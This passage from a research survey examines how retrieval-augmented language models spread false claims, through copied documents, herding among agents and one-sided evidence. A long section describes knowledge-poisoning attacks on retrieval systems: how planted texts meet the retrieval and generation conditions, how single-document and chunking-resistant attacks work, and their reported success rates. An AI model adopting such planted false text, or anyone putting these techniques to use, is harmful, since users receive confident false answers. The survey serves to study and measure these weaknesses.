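With these error rates, and if a claim must reach 99.9% belief to be accepted, a false claim is likely to be accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. The actual rate can be lower. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive. Only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative, and another five were presented as positive.

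Demanding more evidence does not always help. If too few negative results are published, the average published result raises belief in a false claim, and a longer series of results makes that claim more likely to be accepted. With a false-positive rate of 25% and a false-negative rate of 20%, stricter standards increase the share of false claims that are accepted when negative results are less than about 30% as likely to be published as positive ones. True claims are nearly always accepted in the model, but many false ones are too when negative results are scarce, so acceptance is then weak evidence of truth.

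The basic model leaves out some features of real science that would make the outcome less bleak. Editors may find a negative result more interesting once most people believe the claim, and adding this to the model greatly reduces the number of false claims accepted. Researchers can also lose interest in a claim before settling it, or notice that an accepted fact conflicts with others.

In Greenberg's case the negative results were published, but hardly anyone cited them. For someone who finds papers by following citations, that is much the same as if they had never been published. A retriever could filter evidence in a similar way if, as with the dripping tap, it scores a page that gives a figure above one that doesn't, even when the second page has good reasons for leaving it out. If the language model then treats the top results as a fair sample of what is known, it makes the same mistake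 as the readers in Nissen and colleagues' model.

### Five documents or one document five times

The calculations so far assume that each private check or published test is a new observation. A reader who makes that assumption about documents copied from one another becomes far too confident.

Suppose the prior odds on a claim are 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%. Five documents support it, and each is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the documents are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3 five times:

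1/9 × 3⁵ = 27.

The odds are now 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. But if four of the documents copied the fifth, only one factor of 3 applies, so the odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

Many real documents fall between these extremes, such as five journalists' reports of one press conference. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this. If the errors of k sources are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, the sources are worth

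k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Applied to the five documents, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Worth in independent documents | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 to 1 | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Even a modest correlation between documents removes much of their support. As k grows, the documents' combined worth approaches that of 1/ρ independent documents, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand documents are worth less than two independent ones. The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no reports. For three agreeing reports from one source, each 65% reliable and with a correlation of 0.3, Shao and colleagues calculate an exact worth of 1.7 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.9.

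To use any of this, a reader has to know how the documents are related. A RAG system usually gives the model k passages, perhaps with file names or web addresses, but no record of who copied whom. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method working from the reports alone can generally tell copying from independent support. Five people who each measured a dripping tap could produce the same five passages as one person who measured it and four who copied the result. The right odds are 27 to 1 if all five measured it and 1 to 3 if only one did, so any rule that gives the same answer to the same text must be wrong in at least one case.

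A cautious reader can still do better than counting documents. Suppose each document would be right 75% of the time on its own, and the reader thinks it equally likely that all five are independent or that they all copy one source. The odds that the claim is true are then about 0.44 to 1, a probability of 30%. This is close to the result for pure copying, because copies always agree, while independent sources that are each wrong a quarter of the time would often disagree.

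Bara also measured how ignoring shared origins affects estimates of uncertainty. Language-model agents read invented documents and reported estimates, and a formula combined the estimates as if they were independent. With one report from one source, the calculated range of uncertainty contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports from that source, the range was narrower but no closer to the true value, and contained it only 26% of the time.

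Filtering out passages that look alike did little to recover the true origins of the reports. The number of separate groups that a similarity filter detected changed by 1.4 on average when Bara varied how similarly the reports were written, but by only 0.04 when the number of true sources changed fourfold.

Experiments have given mixed results on how far language models count copies as confirmation. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports that repeated copies moved models from "unsure" to "true", whereas Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. When Shao and colleagues told models exactly how the reports depended on one another, the two strongest models they tested weighed them almost perfectly. But knowing the relationship may not be enough.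 In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 recognised that two reports came from one medical trial and still usually counted the later one as independent support.

### Where a summarizer differs

People in the cascade model see only what others chose. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider a version in which people see all earlier signals. There, a long enough run of contrary signals eventually changes everyone's behaviour, even after most people have chosen wrongly. A summarizer that reads documents containing data is in this better position. But if it reads a dozen household-tips sites that copied a number from a blog, it sees only choices, because the cascade has already happened among the people who wrote the sites.

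Models still follow a crowd when they read the content themselves. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted an experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. They ran separate populations of agents for each of 13 language models. Each agent chose four songs from a list of 48 titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had.

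These counts pulled the recommendations away from those of agents who chose independently. The average divergence was about nine times that of the human experiment when the titles were in random order, and four times when the most popular came first. People's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the models showed no consistent correction. The comparison with people is loose, because they listened to music and downloaded it, and a song recommendation has no right answer. The experiment does resemble retrieval in an important way, because popularity affected which songs an agent read.

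Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on general benchmarks herded less. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite pattern among agents that judge applications in turn, with large models agreeing more than 99.9% of the time. It attributes the agreement to later agents adopting the first agent's decision, but high agreement alone doesn't establish that, because capable models might reach the same decision separately. Hashemi and colleagues' result is easier to interpret because they had independent agents for comparison.

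The cascade model also requires agents to act one after another. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, use a similar model to reproduce herding among language models that act in sequence. A single RAG answer has no such sequence, since the model reads all k passages together. Double counting can happen within a single answer, but a cascade requires people or other systems to publish what they learned from that answer where a later retriever can find it.

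If such a loop forms, it will lack the independent signal that each new person brings in the cascade model, even if the cascade hides it. A language model brings the same training knowledge to every conversation, and that training may include the web pages it now retrieves. A million answers from one model are therefore far from a million separate checks. Asking a different model helps less than one might hope, because more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes as one another, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds.

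### One summarizer for very many readers

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025. Google's AI answers appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of searches that returned one rose from 42% to 67%. The AI answers were less varied in content than ordinary search results in every category they examined.

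In the cascade model, a first person whose signal is more accurate than everyone else's closely resembles such a widely trusted source. Even if the advantage is slight, the second person follows the first regardless of their own signal, and a cascade begins at once. Later people would be better off if the first person's signal were slightly less accurate than everyone else's, because the second person's choice would then reveal some of their own information. Similarly, readers who correctly judge an AI answer to be more reliable than their own impressions may each be right to defer to it, but what each of them knows then never reaches anyone else.

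*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback between an AI system and the people it learns from. Everyone starts with one noisy but unbiased estimate of some quantity. At each step, people average the beliefs of those they listen to with the AI's output, and the AI updates its output towards a weighted average of people's current beliefs. The ideal result is the simple average of all the original estimates.

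Even without AI, people who mostly listen to their own group fall short of this ideal. Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority group, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups. In the model, the majority's original estimates end up with 76% of the weight, although the majority makes up only 67% of the population. An AI that learns from current beliefs absorbs this distortion and passes it back to everyone.

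Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some range of training weights improves learning across many different social networks and patterns of AI use if the AI system updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but essentially none does if it updates faster. In their model, systems that each specialise in one topic always improve learning, and replacing them with a single general system makes learning worse on at least one topic. This result generously assumes that each specialised system learns only from the group with first-hand information about its topic.

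The theorem concerns retraining, and nobody has worked out what the threshold would be in days or months. A search tool can retrieve a page soon after it is published, without waiting for a new model, so AI search could plausibly be on the fast side of the threshold. The model also leaves out fresh evidence, which could correct a shared error, and deliberate falsehoods, which would introduce an error that even a perfect average of the original estimates would contain.

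One advantage of a shared summarizer over a scattered literature is that its provider can change it for everyone at once. Aral and colleagues found that Google gave AI answers to 1% of their Covid searches in 2024 and 66% in 2025. The searches were identical, so the change must have come from Google's policy or technology. Google could presumably withdraw or correct such answers just as widely, whereas no one could have done the same for the hundreds of papers about β amyloid.

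In the cascade model, correcting the summarizer would be like making a public announcement to everyone in the queue, which could work even with only a little reliable information. But someone at the company first has to notice the error, and a mistaken change would spread just as far. The correction also doesn't change pages that have already copied the summarizer's answer, and a retriever can still return those pages as apparent confirmation.

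## Laboratory tests with planted false documents

Theory can show what happens to a reader who takes copied or one-sided documents at face value. Experimenters can test whether retrieval-augmented models do this by asking a question, adding a false document to the corpus, and asking the question again. *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, standardized this test, and most later experiments build on its definitions.

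### Two conditions for a planted text

An attacker picks M target questions and a false target answer for each, R_i for question Q_i. The attacker writes N texts for every question and adds them to the corpus D, without seeing what else is in it and without access to the model. If Γ is the set of all the added texts, the retriever now searches D ∪ Γ and passes the k best texts, E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ), to the model. The attacker chooses Γ to maximize

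(1/M) Σ_i 1[LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 if it doesn't. This average is the attack success rate. For someone who wanted to spread the false figure about dripping taps, Q would be the question about litres per year and R would be 20,000.

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a planted text. The retrieval condition is that the text is among the k texts the retriever returns. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when it reads the planted text alone. They expect a text that meets the second condition to be more likely to produce the target answer when the model also reads other texts. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how well the planted text works when those other texts contradict it.

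The conditions are hard to meet together because the retriever favors text close to the question, and the closest text is the question itself, which contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted copies of the question, the retriever returned them every time, but the model gave the target answer to only 3% of the questions they took from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. When they planted texts tuned only to control the model's output, the retriever never returned them, and the success rate was 2%.

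In a comparison closer to ordinary misinformation, Zou and colleagues planted five false passages per question that supported the target answer but had no special features to attract the retriever. These passages filled about half the context and produced the target answer on 69% of the questions. The rate was 57% on MS MARCO, which uses web documents, and 100% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. So a false page that deals directly with the question may reach the model and change its answer without any technical trick. Few accidental errors would be this effective, though, because a language model wrote these passages to produce one particular answer and tested whether they did.

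### From five texts to one

The full attack, designed to meet both conditions, planted five texts for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions. PaLM 2, then one of Google's best models, gave the target answer to 97 of them. The corpus held 2,681,468 clean texts, so the texts planted for any one question made up about two in a million. Research on knowledge poisoning began with this result.

The size of the corpus matters less than it seems to, because the model received only five passages. On average, 4.8 of them came from the attacker. These displaced accurate passages, so the model could only follow a nearly unanimous set of documents or ignore them. The five planted texts also looked like five separate sources, although they had a single author. The attack therefore deliberately produces the kind of amplification that the household-tips sites produced by copying the blog.

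Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked how much correct evidence such an attack has to overcome. They ran 50 questions from Natural Questions through an unpoisoned system and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each of the top five passages supported the correct answer. For most questions, fewer than three did. Five planted texts can therefore outnumber the supporting passages even without displacing any of them.

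Zhang and colleagues argue that planting so many texts takes a lot of effort and makes detection more likely. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one per question. The rest of the context comes from unpoisoned documents, so the attack works only if the model bases its answer on the false text rather than on any correct evidence retrieved with it.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks under this limit, including their own and AuthChain, an earlier single-document attack. The ranges below cover four small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

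| Attack, with one text per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG (stronger version) | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

PoisonedRAG succeeded on fewer than half of the questions when it planted one text instead of five, while attacks designed to use only one did much better. A single false document can evidently outweigh correct evidence, at least with small models.

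However, the corpora were very small. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the corpus was false, and the retriever could return texts planted for other questions. For MS MARCO, they indexed 9,139 clean passages, and the retriever returned a planted text for only 66% of the questions. ToxicRAG succeeded on 61 to 63% of all the questions. It failed there mainly when the retriever returned no planted text. Once a planted text was in the context, clean passages seldom seem to have prevented the false answer.

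The ranking of the attacks is also less certain than the table suggests. Each figure comes from one run of 100 questions, and the attacks may have been tested on different questions. When Lu and colleagues reran ToxicRAG on Natural Questions for another comparison, using Llama 3 8B and the same nominal settings, it succeeded on 71%, compared with 88% in the main test. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best competing attack anywhere in the table.

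### Attackers who do not know the question

In CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG, the attacker still has to know the target question, but people ask for the same fact in many ways. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) instead use an attacker who knows what the targeted fact is about but never sees the test question. This attacker picks a fact in a genuine document, such as a medical article, and writes one false version of the document.

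Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with GPT-4o mini on each of three collections, which covered biomedical papers, financial reports and world events. In each trial they added one false document, asked a question, and then removed the document. The correct document stayed in the corpus throughout.

On the biomedical questions, the false document reached the top five results in 75.7% of trials. The reported success rate of 78.3% covers only those trials. Over all trials, the attack worked 59.3% of the time, compared with 39.2% for PoisonedRAG in the same test. On the other two collections, the retriever nearly always returned the false document, and the overall success rates were 95.5% for financial reports and 74.8% for world events.

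The distinction between all trials and trials with successful retrieval matters for a common suggestion, which is to give the model more passages so that honest evidence dilutes the false document. These are the results for the biomedical questions:

| Passages given to the model | False document retrieved | Success when retrieved | Success in all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
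| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

A longer context made the model less likely to repeat the false claim when the false document was in that context. But longer contexts also included the document more often, and the two effects almost exactly cancelled out.

Adding correct documents to the corpus helped more. With five documents that gave the correct answer in different words, the attack's success rate when the false document was retrieved fell from 78% to 63%. The retriever also returned the false document less often, so the attack must have worked in fewer than 48% of all trials. The attack was weaker still when one document had to mislead users about many facts. The retriever returned that document in 40% of trials, and the overall success rate was 19%.

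### Chunking and reranking

Many of the early experiments index each planted text whole and pass the retrieved texts straight to the model. In practice, developers usually split documents into chunks, and many add a reranker, a second model that reads each retrieved passage together with the question and scores how well the passage answers it.

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested attacks with and without these steps. With GPT-4o and Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped from 88% to 13%. The success rates of two newer attacks dropped from 90% to 15% and from 94% to 32%.

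Nie and colleagues argue that the older attacks fail because the attacker designs the text as a whole but the system scores it in chunks. To measure how much similarity is lost, they divided the similarity score of a planted document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. At the smallest chunk size, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. Rerankers reliably selected chunks only when the ratio was at least about 0.7.

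They then built an attack called CRCP to survive both chunking and reranking. It succeeded on 93% of the questions without these steps and on 92% with them. A version of CRCP aimed only at the retriever succeeded on 14%, about the same as PoisonedRAG, which supports their explanation of why the older attacks failed. But in the main setting, CRCP's attacker also has the advantage of being able to practise on openly available models of the same type as the target's.

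Nie and colleagues report using very short chunks of 128 to 512 characters, and 128 characters is only about 20 words. OpenAI's default of 800 tokens is roughly 3,000 characters. A short planted text would often fit entirely within a chunk that size, although it might share the chunk with other material. The drop to 13% may therefore overstate the protection that ordinary chunking gives.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, agree that chunking weakens older attacks, but they find that reranking has little effect. They used chunks of 128 tokens and gave Llama 3 8B the best three. On questions about the Harry Potter books, AuthChain, the strongest earlier attack, succeeded 54% of the time, and their own attack, Confundo, 88%. With a reranker, AuthChain succeeded 55% of the time and Confundo 78%. Rewording the questions lowered the older attacks' success by a further 40 to 50%, but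 Confundo's by only 7%.

The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Nie and colleagues added chunking and reranking together, so their results for the older attacks don't show how much each one contributed. Their reranker also discards passages, whereas Hu and colleagues describe theirs as changing the order in which the model sees them. Moving a planted text from first place to third is a much milder change than removing it.

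Both studies give good reason to doubt that the older success rates predict how often attacks would succeed against systems with these steps. But they give little reason to treat the steps as a defence, since attackers who planned for them succeeded about as often as before. Honest mistakes may also get through. According to Nie and colleagues, rerankers favour coherent passages that answer the question directly, and a web page that states a wrong figure without hedging fits that description.

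### Newer and larger models

Newer models were not clearly safer in these tests. With chunking and reranking in place, CRCP succeeded on 96% of the Natural Questions items with DeepSeek-R1 and 94% with Qwen3-Max, compared with 93% for Llama 2 7B, a much older and smaller model. Confundo succeeded 86 to 92% of the time across a range of models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers tuned the MIRAGE documents with one model, but the documents also worked on another, succeeding 86% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

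Chen and colleagues also tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 with two false pages on a news site they had invented. They added the pages to the search results the model could use, so the test covered the model's judgement but not retrieval. GPT-5 repeated a false legal detail about US sanctions from one page and cited the page beside reputable sources. The other page contradicted a Reuters report about a plane crash and cited official bulletins that did not exist. GPT-5's answer acknowledged the contradiction but still favoured the page, and suggested that the Reuters report might reflect an early account.

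These cases show that a strong model can give too much weight to an unknown site even when better sources are available to it. But two selected examples can't establish a success rate, and GPT-5 is no longer current.

More capable models may even be more vulnerable to some attacks. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the model reaches a false answer by combining statements from separate documents, none of which contains that answer. The paper reports success rates above 80%. Across models from 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the larger ones were more vulnerable, presumably because they are better at drawing the intended conclusion.

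InceptionRAG also shows that each planted text need not meet the generation condition by itself, since neither document would produce the target answer alone. If the model cited one of the two documents, the citation could be faithful, because the model had relied on that document, but a reader who checked it would not find the claim there.

### What attack success rate hides

Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the response. In one of their examples, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook. A response that named Tim Cook only to correct the error would count as a success. In Liu's terms for propagation, the measure detects whether a claim is present, but not whether the model endorses or rejects it.

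Zou and colleagues also checked responses by hand and found similar success rates. The rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%, and PaLM 2's rose from 97% to 98%. Counting matches is fairly reliable when the planted texts fill the context, because the model is then unlikely to mention any other answer.

Mixed responses seem to be more common in the experiments by Nie and colleagues. When PoisonedRAG attacked GPT-4o without chunking or reranking, the correct answer appeared in 33% of responses, and the target answer had a success rate of 88%. These shares add up to 121%, so if they cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both answers. A reader of such a response might be confused or notice a dispute rather than believe the false answer.

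Attack success rate also doesn't account for how often the system is wrong without an attack. Zou and colleagues' system answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly before they planted any false documents. The attack produced the target answer 97% of the time, but it could have changed at most 70% of the answers from right to wrong. For most of the other questions, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

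The success rate of a weak attack can overstate the harm. After chunking and reranking, PoisonedRAG still had a 12% success rate against Qwen3-Max, but the share of responses with the correct answer barely changed, from 58.2% to 58.1%. Some of the successes may have been errors the model would have made anyway, and others may have been responses that gave both the correct answer and the attacker's target answer. Lu and colleagues avoid counting the model's existing errors by excluding cases in which it gave the target answer before the attack.

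The choice of judge can make an even larger difference. MIRAGE's 78% on biomedical questions comes from using a language model to judge whether each response was wrong and reflected the false document. With a different model, trained to decide whether one text implies another, the figure was 10%. Chen and colleagues prefer the language-model judge because it agreed much better with human labels, but that comparison used the questions about world events, so the 78% for biomedical questions is less certain.

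The success rate doesn't measure which source the model credits, either. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues required the model to choose a single document and answer from it. When the retriever had returned the false document, the model chose it 71% of the time on the biomedical questions. If the model had been free to choose its citations, it might have credited a trusted page instead, as in the citation laundering that Guo studies.

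### Cause and frequency

These experiments can establish cause. In the cleanest designs, such as MIRAGE's, only the planted text changes, while the question, retriever, model and genuine documents stay the same. If the target answer then appears far more often, the planted text caused the increase. Researchers can rarely make this comparison with a live search tool, because its index and model may change between searches.

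A false document misleads a user only if someone writes it, the system indexes it, the retriever returns it for the user's question, and the model adopts its claim. Experimenters guarantee the first two steps and measure only the last two, so their results don't show how often false documents mislead people in ordinary use.

If one question in 10,000 had a false document in the corpus as effective as MIRAGE's, then at a 59% success rate users would get the false answer to about six questions in 100,000. If one question in 100 had such a document, the figure would be about six in 1,000. The laboratory results fit both cases equally well because the tests don't measure how common such documents are.

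Zou and colleagues cite earlier work that found it possible to maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but this doesn't show how many would be poisoned in practice. Few people may want to make such edits, and editors may catch those who try. Site owners could also add false text to their own pages, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a defense against companies that copy web content without permission. They added false text, invisible to visitors, to the homepage of a fictitious academic. A RAG system that had correctly answered 40 questions about the person could then answer only two.

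These attacks are also better evidence about propagation than about transmutation. The planted texts usually present the false answer as established fact, so a model that repeats it confidently adds no certainty that the source lacked. Tests with such texts can't show whether a model would keep a hedge like the one in the blog about dripping taps.

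## Laboratory tests of how models weigh and restate what they retrieve

Most people who publish a wrong figure are not trying to deceive a language model. The dripping-tap blogger didn't tune the page for a retriever or test it on a model before posting it. Whether readers are given 20,000 litres as a fact depends on how much weight the model gives the blog relative to other pages, and on how it restates the blog's wording.

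### Relevance and the look of rigour

In an early test, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) showed models two passages from real web pages that disagreed on a yes-or-no question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which answer the model gave. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, and calculated its win rate, the share of pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer. They then edited the passages and measured the win rates again.

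Making a passage more relevant to the question substantially increased its win rate, even when the edit only added an opening line stating which question the text was about. Edits that tend to persuade people, such as adding scientific references or making the tone more objective, had no effect on the win rate or slightly lowered it.

The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, and they were not shown web addresses or dates. But if the pattern holds more widely, relevance matters both in retrieval and when the model weighs the passages, so the blog would have an advantage over the water agency's page at both stages.

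Newer models give more weight to sources that appear rigorous, but they don't reliably distinguish real rigour from the appearance of it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the other three. The models largely ignored that source when it made a bare claim. When it described a sensible method, the models' estimates moved most of the way towards its figure, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further movement.

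One of the impossible statistics was a margin of error for customer retention that spanned 0.06 percentage points, from a sample of 2,400. A sample that size would normally give a range of about 3.5 points. When asked to review the statistics in this claim alone, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the figure in only 12 to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the source roughly half to three-quarters of the time. Kawada and Kellis use "recruitment" to mean whether a check a model can perform affects its decision, and they point out that a model can correctly reject an answer and adopt it anyway.

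Pradhan and Goley also tried instructing the models to check the numbers. They conclude that no instruction made the models selective, because those that reduced trust in impossible statistics also reduced trust in valid ones. That seems a little overstated for the stronger models. On a scale where 1 means fully adopting the source's estimate, an instruction to check for consistency lowered Opus 4.5's reliance on the source by 0.24 when the source's statistics were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid.

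### Source names and repeated text

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of a source's name. They showed 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, and had each model choose between the two values. They measured how far the model's answer probabilities shifted when they named a source above each table. The sources were also invented, so no model could draw on a real newspaper's reputation.

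Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. This preference would help against an amateur blog's figure if the water agency had published its own.

When the researchers showed the social media table twice, under two different usernames, every model reversed the ranking and favoured that table over the government's. The average shift was 34 percentage points, and it was almost as large, at 30 points, when both copies were attributed to the same user. But when a single table carried both usernames, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government table. The models were responding to repeated text much more than to the number of people behind it. This matters for RAG because a retriever returns each copy of a page as a separate passage.

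Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success training one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, which cut the effect by up to 79%. The models they tested had to answer without reasoning first, and none was among the strongest available.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* includes stronger models and a different task. Each model read news reports about invented people and judged whether a claim in them was true. These are the shares of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

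| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

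Copies persuaded the two small models, and the note had no significant effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. That model gave more weight to reports in different words, although different wording does not show that anyone gathered the facts separately.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. Three copies of one story should count as one report, and the model accepted 64% of the claims based on one report. With the note, it called most of the claims false. When the researchers let it answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note, which is a more sensible response to an unverified story about a stranger.

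Copying is common enough for this to matter. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample held only about 28% of the collection, so many articles' near-copies were left out.

Telling a model to count each source once can make its probability estimates less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave models several reports from each source and varied how closely the errors of those reports were related. When the errors were independent, each extra report added information, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly and ignored the extra reports, so their estimates moved further from the correct ones. The instruction also hurt the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when errors were independent, but it helped when the reports were pure copies.

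Real outlets have reputations, and *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested how these affect seven models that read both images and text. It compared the effect of an outlet's name on credibility ratings with the effect of the article's evidence, and reports that the name had 3.4 times the effect of the evidence in one model and less than half the effect in another. With such differences, the agency's name could lead one assistant to accept a wrong figure and have little effect on another.

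### Recognising the better source and using it

A source's name is only a rough guide to its reliability, and its past record is a better one. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models two reports that contradicted each other. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. A model that used the records properly would switch its answer every time.

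GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both identified the more reliable source in every case. Swapping the records changed GPT-5.4's choices by 6 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 100, a large improvement between two generations from one developer. The improvement isn't universal. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records did not change its choices.

The order of the reports affects newer models less. Changing it shifted the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 44 points, Qwen3.6-27B by 28, Qwen3.8-27B by 8 and GPT-6 Sol by 0.2.

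GPT-6 Sol, the newer model, was worse than GPT-5.4 at taking into account whether sources shared an origin. In one test, two speakers either passed on the same observation or each passed on a separate one. This difference moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. In a second test, which also varied the sources' records and the quality of their evidence, it moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. So a newer model can be much better at using one kind of evidence about sources while giving less weight to another.

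Presentation can also change how much a model uses facts about its sources. When Zhang and colleagues restated those facts in plain prose, the effect of swapping the records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1 point to 26. It reached 64 when they organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing them. A RAG developer who passes the model only text and a file name leaves out both these facts and the rule.

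### When training already supplies an answer

Training gives a model some protection against errors about familiar things. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, when phi4 was given three copies of a false claim that contradicted a well-known fact, it accepted the claim 24% of the time, compared with 90% for claims about invented people. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 16% and 76%.

But the models resisted legitimate updates to known facts just as strongly. After three copies, phi4 accepted 20% of the updates and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11%. Knowledge from training seems to make models resist any change, right or wrong. It would also help little in the dripping tap example, because few models are likely to have learned a firm figure for household drips.

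### Broader claims in summaries

Once a model has accepted a passage, it has to restate it in its own words. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They classed a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They classed it as restricted if it described only the people studied and used the past tense.

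In one case, researchers found that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. Its description left out the 26-week period, the comparison with a placebo, and the details of the doses and other treatments.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained generalized conclusions. The table shows how many summaries contained such conclusions after a simple request and after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

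| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that naming the error may have made it more likely, as when people try not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They also report that Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalized summaries, twice the number of generalized abstracts, and that difference narrowly missed significance.

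For a human comparison, they used 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The experts were a demanding standard, and other human summarisers, such as university press officers, might have done worse.

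Much of the effect is a change of tense. In the breakdown for the older models, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted conclusion equals the number that changed past tense to present, for every model and request. Changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" extends a result beyond the people studied, but many readers would hardly notice it. The change in the dulaglutide summary is much more serious, but the headline figures count both together.

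The measure also concerns scope more than certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often kept words such as "may" and "suggests". A summary can therefore become too general while keeping its hedges, which is not strictly transmutation. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the possibility that models overuse general statements because they overestimate how credible such statements are.

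### Lost hedges

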